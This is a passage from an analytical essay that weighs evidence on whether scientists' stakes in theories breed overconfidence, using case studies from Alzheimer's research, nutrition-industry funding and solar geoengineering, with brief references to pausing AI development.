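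### What happens when a leading scientist dies

When a leading scientist dies early, researchers get something fairly close to a rerun of a field's history with different leaders. Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

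After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield, who tackled its central questions but drew on other literature. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations grew by about 38%.

Hardly any of the stars could have blocked these newcomers themselves. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had mostly been unwilling to challenge a dominant figure. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. It also seems to have been weaker where the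 star's former collaborators sat on funding panels, though that comparison is less certain.

This is better evidence than the historical cases, because deaths, especially sudden ones, have little to do with where a subfield was heading. It shows that a leader's presence keeps some good work out of a subfield, but not that the leaders were wrong. The new papers added to earlier work more than they overturned it, and a scientist can deter rivals simply by being very good.

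### How long refuted claims survive

*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined how quickly a strong test settles a dispute. In 1993, two large observational studies linked vitamin E supplements to a roughly 40% lower risk of heart disease. In 2000, a large randomised trial, HOPE, found no benefit. The researchers read samples of the articles that cited the 1993 studies and rated each as favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or undecided.

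In 1997, 77% of the articles were favourable to vitamin E, and in 2005, five years after HOPE, 50% still were. In 2006, about 62% of citing articles still favoured beta-carotene against cancer, and about the same share favoured oestrogen against dementia, though both claims had also been refuted. The trials that contradicted beta-carotene were by then at least ten years old, and nine of the ten favourable articles did not mention them. Defenders of vitamin E did discuss the unfavourable trials, but suggested that they had used the wrong form of the vitamin, treated patients whose disease was too advanced, or stopped too soon.

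These figures exaggerate how many doctors still believed in vitamin E, because people who cite an old study are often its supporters. Among articles that cited HOPE in 2005, only 21% were favourable. Citations of the 1993 studies had also fallen much faster than those of other articles from the same journal and year, and treatment guidelines did not recommend the supplement. Medicine had largely abandoned the claim, but a smaller group still believed it. Over the three years sampled, 69% of the articles in specialist journals were favourable, compared with 20% in general medical journals. Specialists have more invested in a claim and also know more about it, so the gap alone does not show which of these kept them loyal. It does suggest that specialists and general physicians would have given an official quite different advice.

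### The amyloid hypothesis

Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how hard it is to tell whether a field is stuck on a wrong idea or being patient with a right one. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques of a protein called amyloid beta and tangles of another called tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of amyloid sets off the disease. *Alzheimer's research* (2019), APM Reports' timeline of the field, records that scientists had identified both proteins before anyone proposed this hypothesis. An official at the National Institute on Aging had also already proposed that pathologists confirm the diagnosis by counting plaques after death. That rule was reasonable, but it meant that finding plaques in confirmed patients was weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the diagnosis already depended on them.

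APM Reports (2019) found that research money had gone to this one theory and left the alternatives unexamined. According to Scientific American's *It's Time to Shift Tactics on Alzheimer's Disease*, scientists with other ideas struggled to win grants and to publish. The article draws on an investigation by the journalist Sharon Begley, who described the amyloid camp as powerful but "neither organized nor nefarious". Akerlof and Michaillat's model would produce this pattern without any conspiracy. However, much of the testimony comes from scientists whose own proposals were rejected. They have stakes too, and they cannot easily tell whether the panels that rejected them were biased.

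By 2019 the critics had a strong case. Companies had tried more than a dozen drugs against amyloid, and the drugs kept failing. In March of that year Biogen stopped two large trials of its antibody aducanumab because it did not seem to help. Months later the company announced that a new analysis showed a benefit at the highest doses in one of the trials, as Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments* recounts. Supporters of the hypothesis argued that earlier trials had treated patients too late or removed too little amyloid. Researchers in other fields with a long run of failures have offered similar explanations. *Chasing the Ghost*, a critique of sepsis research, argues that sepsis investigators blame the design of each failed trial and never the theory behind it.

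For amyloid, the explanation was at least partly right. In 2022 the Clarity AD trial tested another antibody, lecanemab, in people with early disease. Over 18 months, those given the drug declined 27% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Donanemab, an antibody made by Eli Lilly, gave a similar result in 2023, and European regulators first rejected it but later cleared it. *Morbus Alzheimer* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that lecanemab's benefit may last for five years. Removing amyloid slows the disease a little but doesn't stop it.

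A drug aimed at tau, amyloid's main rival, has also done well. Diranersen lowers the amount of tau, and in a mid-stage trial people on the most effective dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who began on a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the same scale, according to Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*. Mid-stage results often shrink in larger trials, and singling out the best dose makes a drug look more effective than it is. But if this result is confirmed, tau will look at least as good a target as amyloid, and the complaint that the field neglected it will be more convincing. However, diranersen relies on a way of silencing genes in the brain that became practical only recently, so more money in the 1990s might not have produced it. Its developer, Biogen, also has as large a stake in amyloid as any company.

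Some researchers in the field may not have been honest. In *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, the journalist Charles Piller describes apparent misconduct in research that supported the amyloid hypothesis. Fraud might explain some of the field's confidence, but it cannot explain why the anti-amyloid antibodies work.

On this evidence, the field was right that amyloid matters but too confident about how much removing it would help. Rivals probably did get too little support, but nobody can say by how many years that delayed progress. One of the defenders' explanations is that the drugs were given too late. Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial is testing this directly by giving donanemab to people before they have symptoms, as Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes. If that fails as well, the explanation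 will be much harder to defend.

### When persistence is useful

Amyloid researchers can fairly reply that if everyone had given up in 2019, patients would not have lecanemab. Promising ideas often do badly in their first tests, which are noisy. If all scientists switched to whatever looked best that year, they could drop a good idea after some bad luck and never collect the evidence that would have brought them back. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose model Holman and Bruner adapted, showed that a group can do better when its members disagree for a while, and stubbornness is one way to sustain that disagreement. Ambition can help too, since a scientist who wants credit has a reason to work on something others have overlooked.

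Zollman called this benefit "transient" diversity, and it depends on the disagreement ending. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner added a participant to his model whose bias no evidence could change, and the honest researchers around it never settled on the truth. The case for persistence also holds only if different people persist with different ideas. When most of a field's money and jobs depend on one idea, its defenders no longer add variety, and their critics are the ones who need protection. The case also requires that an idea's defenders would accept some result as failure, preferably one they have named in advance. Supporters of vitamin E and of amyloid both argued that trials had treated patients too late, and only further trials could show which of them had a point.

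Persistence can be good for research but lead to bad advice. A scientist can reasonably spend a career on an idea with a 10% chance of working. If ten groups each pursue a different such idea, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is a good reason to fund them all. But suppose devotion has led each group to believe that its own idea has a 60% chance. An official who believes all ten will calculate that at least one is practically certain to work (1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%), and will see little reason to slow AI in the meantime.

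## What does nutrition science show?

Nutrition scientists can rarely test their theories decisively. They cannot assign people to diets for decades or keep them from knowing what they eat, so they rely heavily on observational studies, which compare people who already eat differently. Those people also differ in income, smoking and exercise, and they misremember their meals. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, evidence this weak allows a small bias to do lasting harm. Food companies pay for some of the research, many nutrition scientists promote a diet of their own, and governments turn the field's conclusions into official advice.

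### The sugar industry and the Harvard reviews

In the mid-1960s, most scientists who linked heart disease to diet blamed saturated fat. A few, such as the British nutritionist John Yudkin, suspected sugar. The Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group, paid nutritionists at Harvard to write a two-part review of the evidence, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1967. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz described the arrangement in 2016, using documents they had found in archives. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* puts the payment at $48,000 in 2016 dollars. The Harvard researchers never disclosed the payment, and the journal did not then require them to.

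The reviewers had "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent coronary heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, the trade group selected the papers for them, and the senior author, Fredrick Stare, was an ad hoc member of the group's scientific advisory board. Nestle (2016), a professor of nutrition at New York University, reproduced a figure from the reviews in which sugar and saturated fat are both associated with more deaths from heart disease. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) accuse the reviewers of holding studies that implicated sugar to a stricter standard than studies that implicated fat.

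The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that this was ordinary science for its time. The Harvard group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised people's cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry heard of the findings only after that and paid the group to elaborate on them, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). Food companies funded scientists on both sides of the dispute, and the American Heart Association had already told Americans to eat less saturated fat.

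The historians have the stronger argument about the money's effect. Nobody has produced evidence that the Harvard group would have written a different review without it, and these scientists had recently published a result that hurt another sponsor. A later archival study, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, complicates this account by tracing sugar money to Stare, and to the fat theory's best-known champion, Ancel Keys, from 1944, more than two decades before the 1967 review. But the early grants that Stare shared with a Harvard colleague were for research on tooth decay, and taking them doesn't show that either man changed his mind about fat.

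Johns and Oppenheimer think the reviewers' certainty came from views they already held, not from the money. They write that it would be surprising if those views had not pervaded the review, since reviews of this kind usually reflected their authors' intellectual commitments. This defence would clear the Harvard group of being bought, but it would also make them a fair example of the overconfidence Dai worries about. The trade group didn't need to persuade anyone, because it could pay people who already agreed with it, as in Holman and Bruner's account of heart drugs.

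Their confidence reached policymakers through Mark Hegsted, one of the three reviewers, who later helped to draft the 1977 Dietary Goals for the United States and ran the Agriculture Department's work on human nutrition. It's much less clear that the review itself changed anything. Kearns and colleagues deny having concluded that it shaped policy, although Johns and Oppenheimer quote interviews in which members of Kearns's team said it helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Low-fat advice also had plenty of other supporters. The review was right that saturated fat raises cholesterol, but the reviewers were too sure that nothing else in the diet mattered.

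### Fighting tooth decay without eating less sugar

A less famous episode is closer to Dai's argument, because the industry had a solution to propose. By the 1960s, sugar producers could not plausibly deny that sugar causes tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses the industry's internal papers to show that producers instead funded research on enzymes that would break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against decay. Either would have let people keep eating as much sugar as before.

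In 1971 the US government launched a National Caries Program to eliminate tooth decay within a decade. The trade group had cultivated the officials in charge and sent them a report on research priorities. The first call for research proposals incorporated 78% of that report and left out research that could have harmed the industry, such as measuring how much different foods cause decay. The programme did not produce a vaccine that dentists could use.

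This is good evidence that people with a stake can get their preferred solution into a government programme, and that such a solution can crowd out research on restraint. It is weaker evidence for the last step of Dai's argument. Officials at the dental institute already thought it was impractical to get the public to eat less sugar, so they might have ignored that option without encouragement. The papers also don't show that the sugar executives were overconfident about the vaccine. They had a good commercial reason to promote it even if they doubted it would work.

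The same caution applies to a rat study that the trade group funded. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) cites documents showing that the group stopped funding the work after early results linked sugar to raised blood fats, and that the results went unpublished. As with unpublished drug trials, the sponsor may have known what the results showed.

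### How large is the funding effect?

Researchers have counted how often studies reach conclusions that suit their sponsors. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, collected 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk, and had the conclusions classified by people who did not know who had funded each article. Among the studies in which people consumed the drinks, none of the 16 funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19 (Katan, 2007, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*).

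Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Five of the six reviews by authors with industry ties found no clear link. The other 11 reviews reached 12 conclusions, because one reached different conclusions for adults and children, and only 2 of those 12 were that there was no clear link. As in the lawsuit experiment, the reviewers were all reading much the same literature, though they did not all select the same studies from it. The numbers are very small, however, and two of the six reviews with ties had the same lead author. None of the reviews found that sugary drinks did any good. The authors with ties mostly called the evidence inconclusive, a weaker claim than saying the drinks are safe, but just as useful to someone who opposes a tax on them.

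Recent work on meat has found bigger gaps. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) classified 500 studies of meat and health. Of those with industry ties, 69% favoured meat, compared with 9% of those without. The paper describes studies with ties as "16 times more likely" to be favourable, but 16 is the odds ratio, and they were actually about 8 times as likely. *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez, 2025) found that none of 29 industry-linked trials of unprocessed red meat reported worse markers of heart disease risk, while 11 of 15 independent trials did.

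*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) gives the most cautious estimate. It pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others. The confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, just included 1, which would mean no effect.

| Source | What counts as suiting the industry | With ties | Without ties | Ratio |
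|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartres and colleagues | Favourable conclusion, many foods | pooled | pooled | 1.3 |
| Lesser and colleagues | No unfavourable conclusion on drinks | 16 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 1.6 |
| López-Moreno and colleagues | No harm found from red meat | 29 of 29 | 4 of 15 | 3.8 |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | No clear link between sugary drinks and weight | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 |
| Teimouri and colleagues | Favourable conclusion on meat | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 | 8.0 |

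The lowest figure is about the same as the effect in medicine, and the highest is far above it. Much of the excess probably comes from which questions researchers asked. In the trials that López-Moreno and colleagues reviewed, red meat usually looked neutral when compared with other animal protein (16 of 23 trials) and harmful when compared with plant protein (7 of 10). A scientist can run an entirely honest trial comparing beef with chicken and still get a result that beef producers like. Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for study design and quality but not for which health outcomes the studies examined.

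A survey of ten leading nutrition journals, *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, supports the same conclusion. In 2018, 55.6% of articles with food industry involvement had findings that favoured the industry, compared with 9.7% of a sample of other articles. But the share of unfavourable findings was about the same in both groups. If companies had mainly been turning unfavourable results into favourable ones, their articles should have contained fewer unfavourable results. It seems more likely that they paid for studies on topics where they expected favourable results.

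*Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*, however, a 2024 analysis of pooled beef trials that was itself funded by the beef industry, found no difference by funding source. It rated 71% of the industry's studies as having a low risk of bias, compared with 40% of the others. Its point about quality is still plausible, since Chartres and colleagues also found no sign that sponsored studies were done less well. But higher quality doesn't help much if the bias lies in the choice of comparison.

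### Diets, books and causes

These counts are all about money, and Dai is at least as worried about people no company pays. In 2018 John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski argued in the medical journal JAMA that nutrition researchers should disclose more than their funding. Many of these researchers write diet books, and many campaign for a way of eating. Ioannidis and Trepanowski thought readers should know if an author strictly follows a diet the paper discusses, such as a vegan or high-protein one. They accepted that advocacy often has noble motives, but a scientist who has publicly urged people to change their diet will find it awkward to report that the change makes no difference.

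Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy had already set out the main objection in 2016. Everybody has beliefs and a personal history, and researchers can't give them up the way they can give up a consulting fee. Treating them as conflicts of interest might exclude people from panels because of who they are, and it could distract from money, which institutions can control. Because everybody has a diet, disclosing it also gives critics an easy way to dismiss any paper without reading it.

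Lesser and colleagues agree that careers and cherished theories can bias a scientist, but argue that these biases tend to cancel out across a large field, because one scientist may build a career on a theory and another on debunking it. Industry money, they argue, pushes everyone who receives it in the same direction. They cite a study by Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen in which the conclusions of clinical trials were related to authors' financial interests but not to their other competing interests.

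That study is evidence against Dai's claim, although a proper test would need information about interests that authors seldom declare. The argument that biases cancel out holds only where a theory's opponents are about as numerous and well placed as its supporters. Otherwise the majority's biases add up, and assessors who favour their own side can preserve the imbalance. In a field where most people work on solutions to a danger, few would advance their careers by showing that the solutions don't work.

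### The fight over red meat

In autumn 2019 a group called NutriRECS published guidelines in the Annals of Internal Medicine advising adults to keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. Rubin (2020) describes the reaction in *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties*. The group had found no significant link between meat and disease in a dozen randomised trials with about 54,000 participants. Observational studies of millions of people suggested that eating three fewer servings a week lowered the risk very slightly. The panel called its recommendation weak, and 3 of its 14 members voted against it.

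Four days before publication, the physician David Katz and 11 other members of his True Health Initiative, which promotes healthy living, asked the journal to retract the papers. The signatories included Walter Willett and Frank Hu, two of the best-known nutrition researchers at Harvard. Another, John Sievenpiper, had co-written one of the reviews behind the guidelines, though he told the journal's editor, Christine Laine, that he objected only to the recommendation. Laine received about 2,000 emails in half an hour. Katz called the work "information terrorism". An allied group of campaigners asked a district attorney to investigate the journal for reckless endangerment.

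Laine's explanation was that some of the critics had "built their careers on nutrition epidemiology" and were upset to see its limits discussed openly. Their behaviour fits the kind of stake Dai describes, but they also had a serious scientific argument. NutriRECS had graded the evidence using GRADE, a method that ranks randomised trials above observational studies. Katz replied that such a method suits drugs but not diets, since nobody can run a thirty-year blinded trial of eating steak. He and Willett had helped to develop a rival method that gives trials less weight.

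Gordon Guyatt, who chaired the guideline panel, also had a professional stake. He had led the development of evidence-based medicine, the movement that produced GRADE. Each side was therefore defending the kind of evidence on which its leading members had built their reputations, and neither side would see the other's method as neutral.

The two sides also accused each other of taking industry money. Bradley Johnston, who led the guidelines, had earlier published a study of sugar recommendations, funded by a group that food companies support. The True Health Initiative's *Annals of Internal Medicine Red Meat Reports Had No Ties To Industry* reproduces a correction that the journal issued at the end of December 2019 because Johnston had not disclosed a grant from Texas A&M AgriLife Research for work on dietary fats. Beef producers provide about 1.5% of AgriLife's funding. On the critics' side,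 the True Health Initiative's partners included a maker of meat substitutes and a campaign called #NoBeef. *Food fight* (Dyer, 2020) reports that by February 2020 Texas A&M was demanding that Harvard investigate two of the critics.

These disclosures don't help anyone decide whether meat is harmful. When everyone in a dispute has a stake, pointing out the other side's is uninformative, and people have to go back to the evidence. The sides were also the reverse of what Dai predicts for a pause, since people with long careers in the field defended the cautious advice to eat less meat and newcomers wanted to relax it. People with a stake seem to defend whatever they have built, whether that is a warning or a reassurance.

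### A sponsor that paid for an unwelcome result

The journalist Gary Taubes and the physician Peter Attia founded the Nutrition Science Initiative in 2012 to pay for better experiments on obesity. Its main funder was the foundation of the billionaires Laura and John Arnold. The initiative had no product to sell, but Taubes was already known for arguing in popular books that people get fat because carbohydrates raise their insulin, not simply because they eat too many calories.

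One of its first grants went to a team led by Kevin Hall of the National Institutes of Health, who doubted the theory. In a study published in 2016, the team kept 17 overweight or obese men in research wards for eight weeks and controlled everything they ate. For the first four weeks the men ate a diet high in carbohydrates. For the next four they ate the same number of calories with almost no carbohydrates. If Taubes was right, the men should have burned clearly more energy and lost fat faster on the second diet. They burned about 57 more calories a day in one measurement and about 150 in another, and their fat loss slowed.

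Taubes and other supporters of the theory rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that Hall had not randomly assigned the men to diets, that there was no control group, and that the men had already been losing weight in the first four weeks, which made the two periods hard to compare. These are real weaknesses, and Hall's team acknowledged that the men had lost weight unintentionally. But the lack of a control group was obvious before the study began. Anyone who would have accepted a favourable result from the same design was, like Kunda's coffee drinkers, examining unwelcome evidence more strictly.

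The initiative also helped to fund two larger trials, both published in 2018. One, led by Christopher Gardner at Stanford, followed 609 adults for a year and found no significant difference in weight loss between a healthy low-fat and a healthy low-carbohydrate diet. The other was by David Ludwig and Cara Ebbeling, Lesser's co-authors on the 2007 paper about drinks. Ludwig was by then a leading advocate of the insulin theory, and their trial found that people on a low-carbohydrate diet burned about 200 more calories a day. Hall, a sceptic whose own study had gone against the theory, disputed their choice of baseline. These results are roughly what we would expect if allegiance affected findings, but also if two careful teams had measured different things.

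Taubes went on to publish *The Case for Keto* in 2020, while Attia, who had left the initiative, became much less attached to any one diet. The two men had similar stakes but reacted differently to the same disappointments, and a theory about stakes should allow for that. The initiative also deserves credit for paying a skeptic to test its central idea and letting him publish, unlike the sugar producers with their rat study. The research it funded was useful, even though it didn't persuade Taubes.

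### The American guidelines of 2026

The US government revises its dietary guidelines every five years. In December 2024, an advisory committee of 20 outside scientists recommended more beans and lentils and less red and processed meat. The January 2026 guidelines instead emphasized protein, including red meat, and full-fat dairy, while keeping the old limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat. Officials had set aside much of the committee's advice and relied on a separate group of reviewers. Press reports, citing disclosures published with the guidelines, said that several of these reviewers had received money from beef or dairy groups.

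Such ties are not new. In 2022 Mélissa Mialon and colleagues reported that 19 of the 20 members of the 2020 committee had links to food or drug companies. One of Mialon's co-authors, the journalist Nina Teicholz, had written a bestseller defending saturated fat. If nearly all the experts have ties, ties alone cannot explain why one panel recommended beans while another allowed for steak.

The simplest explanation may be that the officials chose the reviewers. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had criticised the official advice against saturated fat before the new guidelines came out. In Dai's third step, experts' confidence passes to policymakers, but a policymaker who already knows what he wants can look for experts who are confident it is right. The experts' stakes then do less to change his mind than to ensure that someone with the right credentials is available to agree with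 him.

Nutrition science best supports the first and third steps of Dai's argument. People in the field clearly acquire stakes in theories, methods and diets as well as in companies, and their views reach government through committees, research programmes and jobs. The evidence that stakes cause overconfidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because much of the funding effect could come from the choice of convenient questions. For the last step, the tooth decay programme is the closest example of a solution displacing restraint, but officials also had other reasons for not restricting sugar.

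When nutrition scientists get something wrong, governments can change the advice. The first American guidelines, in 1980, told people to avoid too much sugar, and 35 years later the eighth edition set a limit of 10% of calories from added sugar. Many people probably ate badly in the meantime, but each new edition gave officials another chance to correct the last. If governments pass up a slowdown because experts were too sure of their safety methods, and AI developers then build something they cannot control, governments may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

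## What does geoengineering show?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Another version, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* estimates that reflecting about 0.5% to 1% of incoming sunlight would offset some of the effects of greenhouse gases. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, so 1% is 3.4 watts. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the Earth by a little under 4 watts per square metre, so reflecting 1% of sunlight could in principle offset most of that warming.

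The carbon dioxide would remain and keep making the oceans more acidic, and the shade could change rainfall in ways that nobody can predict well. The particles would also fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the replacement suddenly stopped after several decades, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive within years, an effect climate scientists call termination shock.

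Solar geoengineering is a clear example of a proposed solution that lets a dangerous activity continue, because it could make climate change seem tolerable while people go on burning fossil fuels. Its researchers rarely offer it for that purpose. David Keith, a physicist and probably the best-known supporter of research on the subject, argued in *Toward a Responsible Solar Geoengineering Research Program* that net emissions must still fall to zero however well geoengineering works. Many of his colleagues avoided the subject for years because people typically saw it as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions, as the climate scientist Jessica Wan explains in O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026).

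### Two decisions it could obstruct

Stakes in solar geoengineering could make it harder for governments both to cut emissions and to agree not to deploy the technology. Harald Stelzer, of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam, also distinguishes two slippery slopes, one from research to deployment and the other towards weaker emission cuts.

The same person can favour one kind of caution and oppose the other. Keith wants emissions to fall to zero, but he has also spent years trying to get outdoor experiments under way. An oil company could benefit from the prospect of geoengineering even if no one ever builds it. Rex Tillerson, who had no career in geoengineering to protect, said of climate change when he was head of Exxon that "it's an engineering problem and it has engineering solutions" (Long and Scott, 2013, *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*).

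Cutting emissions is the closer parallel to pausing AI, because burning fossil fuels causes the danger. An agreement not to deploy solar geoengineering is more like a ban on a risky safety method.

### How research could create its own supporters

The philosopher Dale Jamieson made an argument close to Dai's almost thirty years earlier. Jamieson (1996), in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change*, held that nobody should deliberately alter the climate unless they could reliably predict the consequences and show that these were better than the alternatives. He thought nobody could yet do so, and feared that research would lead to deployment anyway. One reason was a cultural assumption that people should do whatever they can do. Another, drawn from medicine, where he had studied the artificial heart, was that a research programme often creates a community that "functions as an interest group"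 for the technology it is investigating. Its members are the experts and often promise a bright future, so officials find it hard to reject their advice.

This covers most of Dai's four steps. For overconfidence, Jamieson cited psychological research suggesting that expertise sometimes makes people more overconfident, but that research was about experts in general, not people with a stake. He had no evidence from geoengineering itself because the field barely existed. He still supported geoengineering research, without enthusiasm, because geoengineering might one day be the lesser evil. But he wanted ethical review to begin with the research, not when someone wanted to deploy the results.

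Jane Long and Dane Scott described the interests in more detail, under the headings of fortune, fear, fame and fanaticism. They were especially worried about an institution that studied only geoengineering. Its survival would depend on geoengineering remaining a viable option, so it might overstate the benefits and ignore dissenters. They suggested making one institution responsible for emission cuts, adaptation and geoengineering, so that it could reject any one of them without threatening its own survival. They also wanted funders to reward scientists for showing that an idea doesn't work. Under fanaticism they included opponents of geoengineering who misrepresent the facts to stop research, so in their view caution creates vested interests too.

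Other writers describe the problem as lock-in, a state in which past investment makes a course of action hard to leave even when a better one is known. Cairns (2014), in *Climate geoengineering*, reviews concerns that geoengineering could prolong dependence on fossil fuels, that the technology could itself become irreversible, and that experts may already be thinking about it in too narrow a way. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, explains how research could lead to deployment through four kinds of feedback:

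- Research programmes are expensive to start, so a programme that already exists has an advantage over alternatives that might be better.
- Scientists learn by working on the existing approach, which improves while its rivals stand still.
- People get used to it, and children who grow up with it regard it as normal.
- Each country that starts a programme gives other countries a reason to speed up their own.

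The first two could happen in almost any science. Solar geoengineering is unusual because small experiments cannot show how it would affect the global climate. McKinnon argues that at some point the only remaining test is to deploy it. Termination shock could then make it dangerous to stop, even if everyone involved had come to think that starting was a mistake. This kind of lock-in would be physical and wouldn't depend on anyone's career.

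McKinnon wants rules that would let an overseer restrict or shut down a programme at the first signs of lock-in, but she does not ask for a moratorium on research. She considers whether any such signs exist an open empirical question.

### A slippery slope or an uphill struggle?

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, Callies (2019) doubts both that research leads to deployment and that deployment would always be wrong. He points out that only about one drug compound in nine gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. He accepts that there are serious moral reasons against deployment, but thinks nobody yet knows whether they are decisive, because they have to be weighed against the effects of climate change at the time.

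The comparison with drugs is less reassuring than it looks, because regulators stop many of the compounds that fail, and Callies himself notes that geoengineering research had no regulator. One success may also be enough, since a single willing government could change the whole world's climate. If six countries ran programmes and each had an independent one-in-nine chance of producing a usable technology, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% (1 − (8/9)⁶). The real chance would be lower, because the programmes would share the same physics and tend to fail for the same reasons.

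*Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (2023) offers a better way to understand the worry that geoengineering research will lead to deployment, which is to treat it as a precautionary argument. Its supporters then need to show a credible way deployment could happen and a harm bad enough to justify guarding against it, but not that deployment is inevitable. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, found that people often raise the concern but have rarely studied how research would lead to deployment.

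Bellamy and Healey (2018), in *'Slippery slope' or 'uphill struggle'?*, asked 16 experts from government, industry, universities and campaign groups to imagine the next twenty years of climate engineering. In a one-day workshop in London, small groups considered two ways of removing carbon dioxide and two of reflecting sunlight. They foresaw so many technical and political obstacles that Bellamy and Healey called the prospect an uphill struggle and recommended that governments encourage research more than restrain it. One group thought the problems with stratospheric particles were serious enough to rule them out and doubted that anyone would ever use them, but still expected research to continue.

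Sixteen people's guesses on a single day are weak evidence about the future, and Bellamy and Healey did not dismiss the slippery slope. The only incentive the groups suggested for reflecting sunlight was government funding, and they do not seem to have expected private investors to pay for it.

Research weakened the case for ocean fertilisation despite the commercial stakes. Between 1993 and 2009, scientists added iron to the sea in about a dozen experiments to make plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide, and companies formed to sell carbon credits from it. The experiments suggested that much less carbon sank to the deep ocean than supporters had hoped, and in 2008 governments agreed to allow fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. A company still fertilised the sea off western Canada without permission in 2012, as Long and Scott describe, but most scientists had moved on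 by then. However, an experiment lasting a few weeks could show iron fertilisation failing, and such a test is much harder to arrange for a technology that has to work on the whole planet for decades.

### The experiments that stopped

Until 2024, proposed outdoor tests of solar geoengineering repeatedly failed to go ahead. In Britain, a project called SPICE planned to pump a small amount of water up to a tethered balloon and spray it into the air. The test carried almost no risk, but it emerged during public discussion that one of the investigators had an interest in intellectual property for the balloon technology, and some people saw the test as a rush towards deployment. The investigators called it off in 2012.

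At Harvard, Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would have released up to two kilograms of particles, such as chalk dust, and measured how they behaved. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and the project's advisory committee recommended a postponement. *Conversable Economist's Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable (2021)* describes the usual objection to such tests, which is that the experiment isn't dangerous but may lead to larger ones and may persuade people that a cheap fix is coming. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment in March 2024.

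A month later, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They wanted to study how the spray moved through the air, as a step towards brightening clouds. City officials had not known about the test and ordered a halt. The city's own consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume. In 2025 E&E News reported documents showing that the team had already been discussing a test over a stretch of ocean larger than Puerto Rico.

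These cases count against a strong version of Jamieson's argument. The researchers were experts who had devoted years to the work, and most of their opponents could not point to a physical danger, yet the researchers failed to get even tiny experiments approved. The teams also behaved differently. The SPICE team gave up its test voluntarily, while the Alameda team avoided telling the people most likely to object.

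### The money that kept coming

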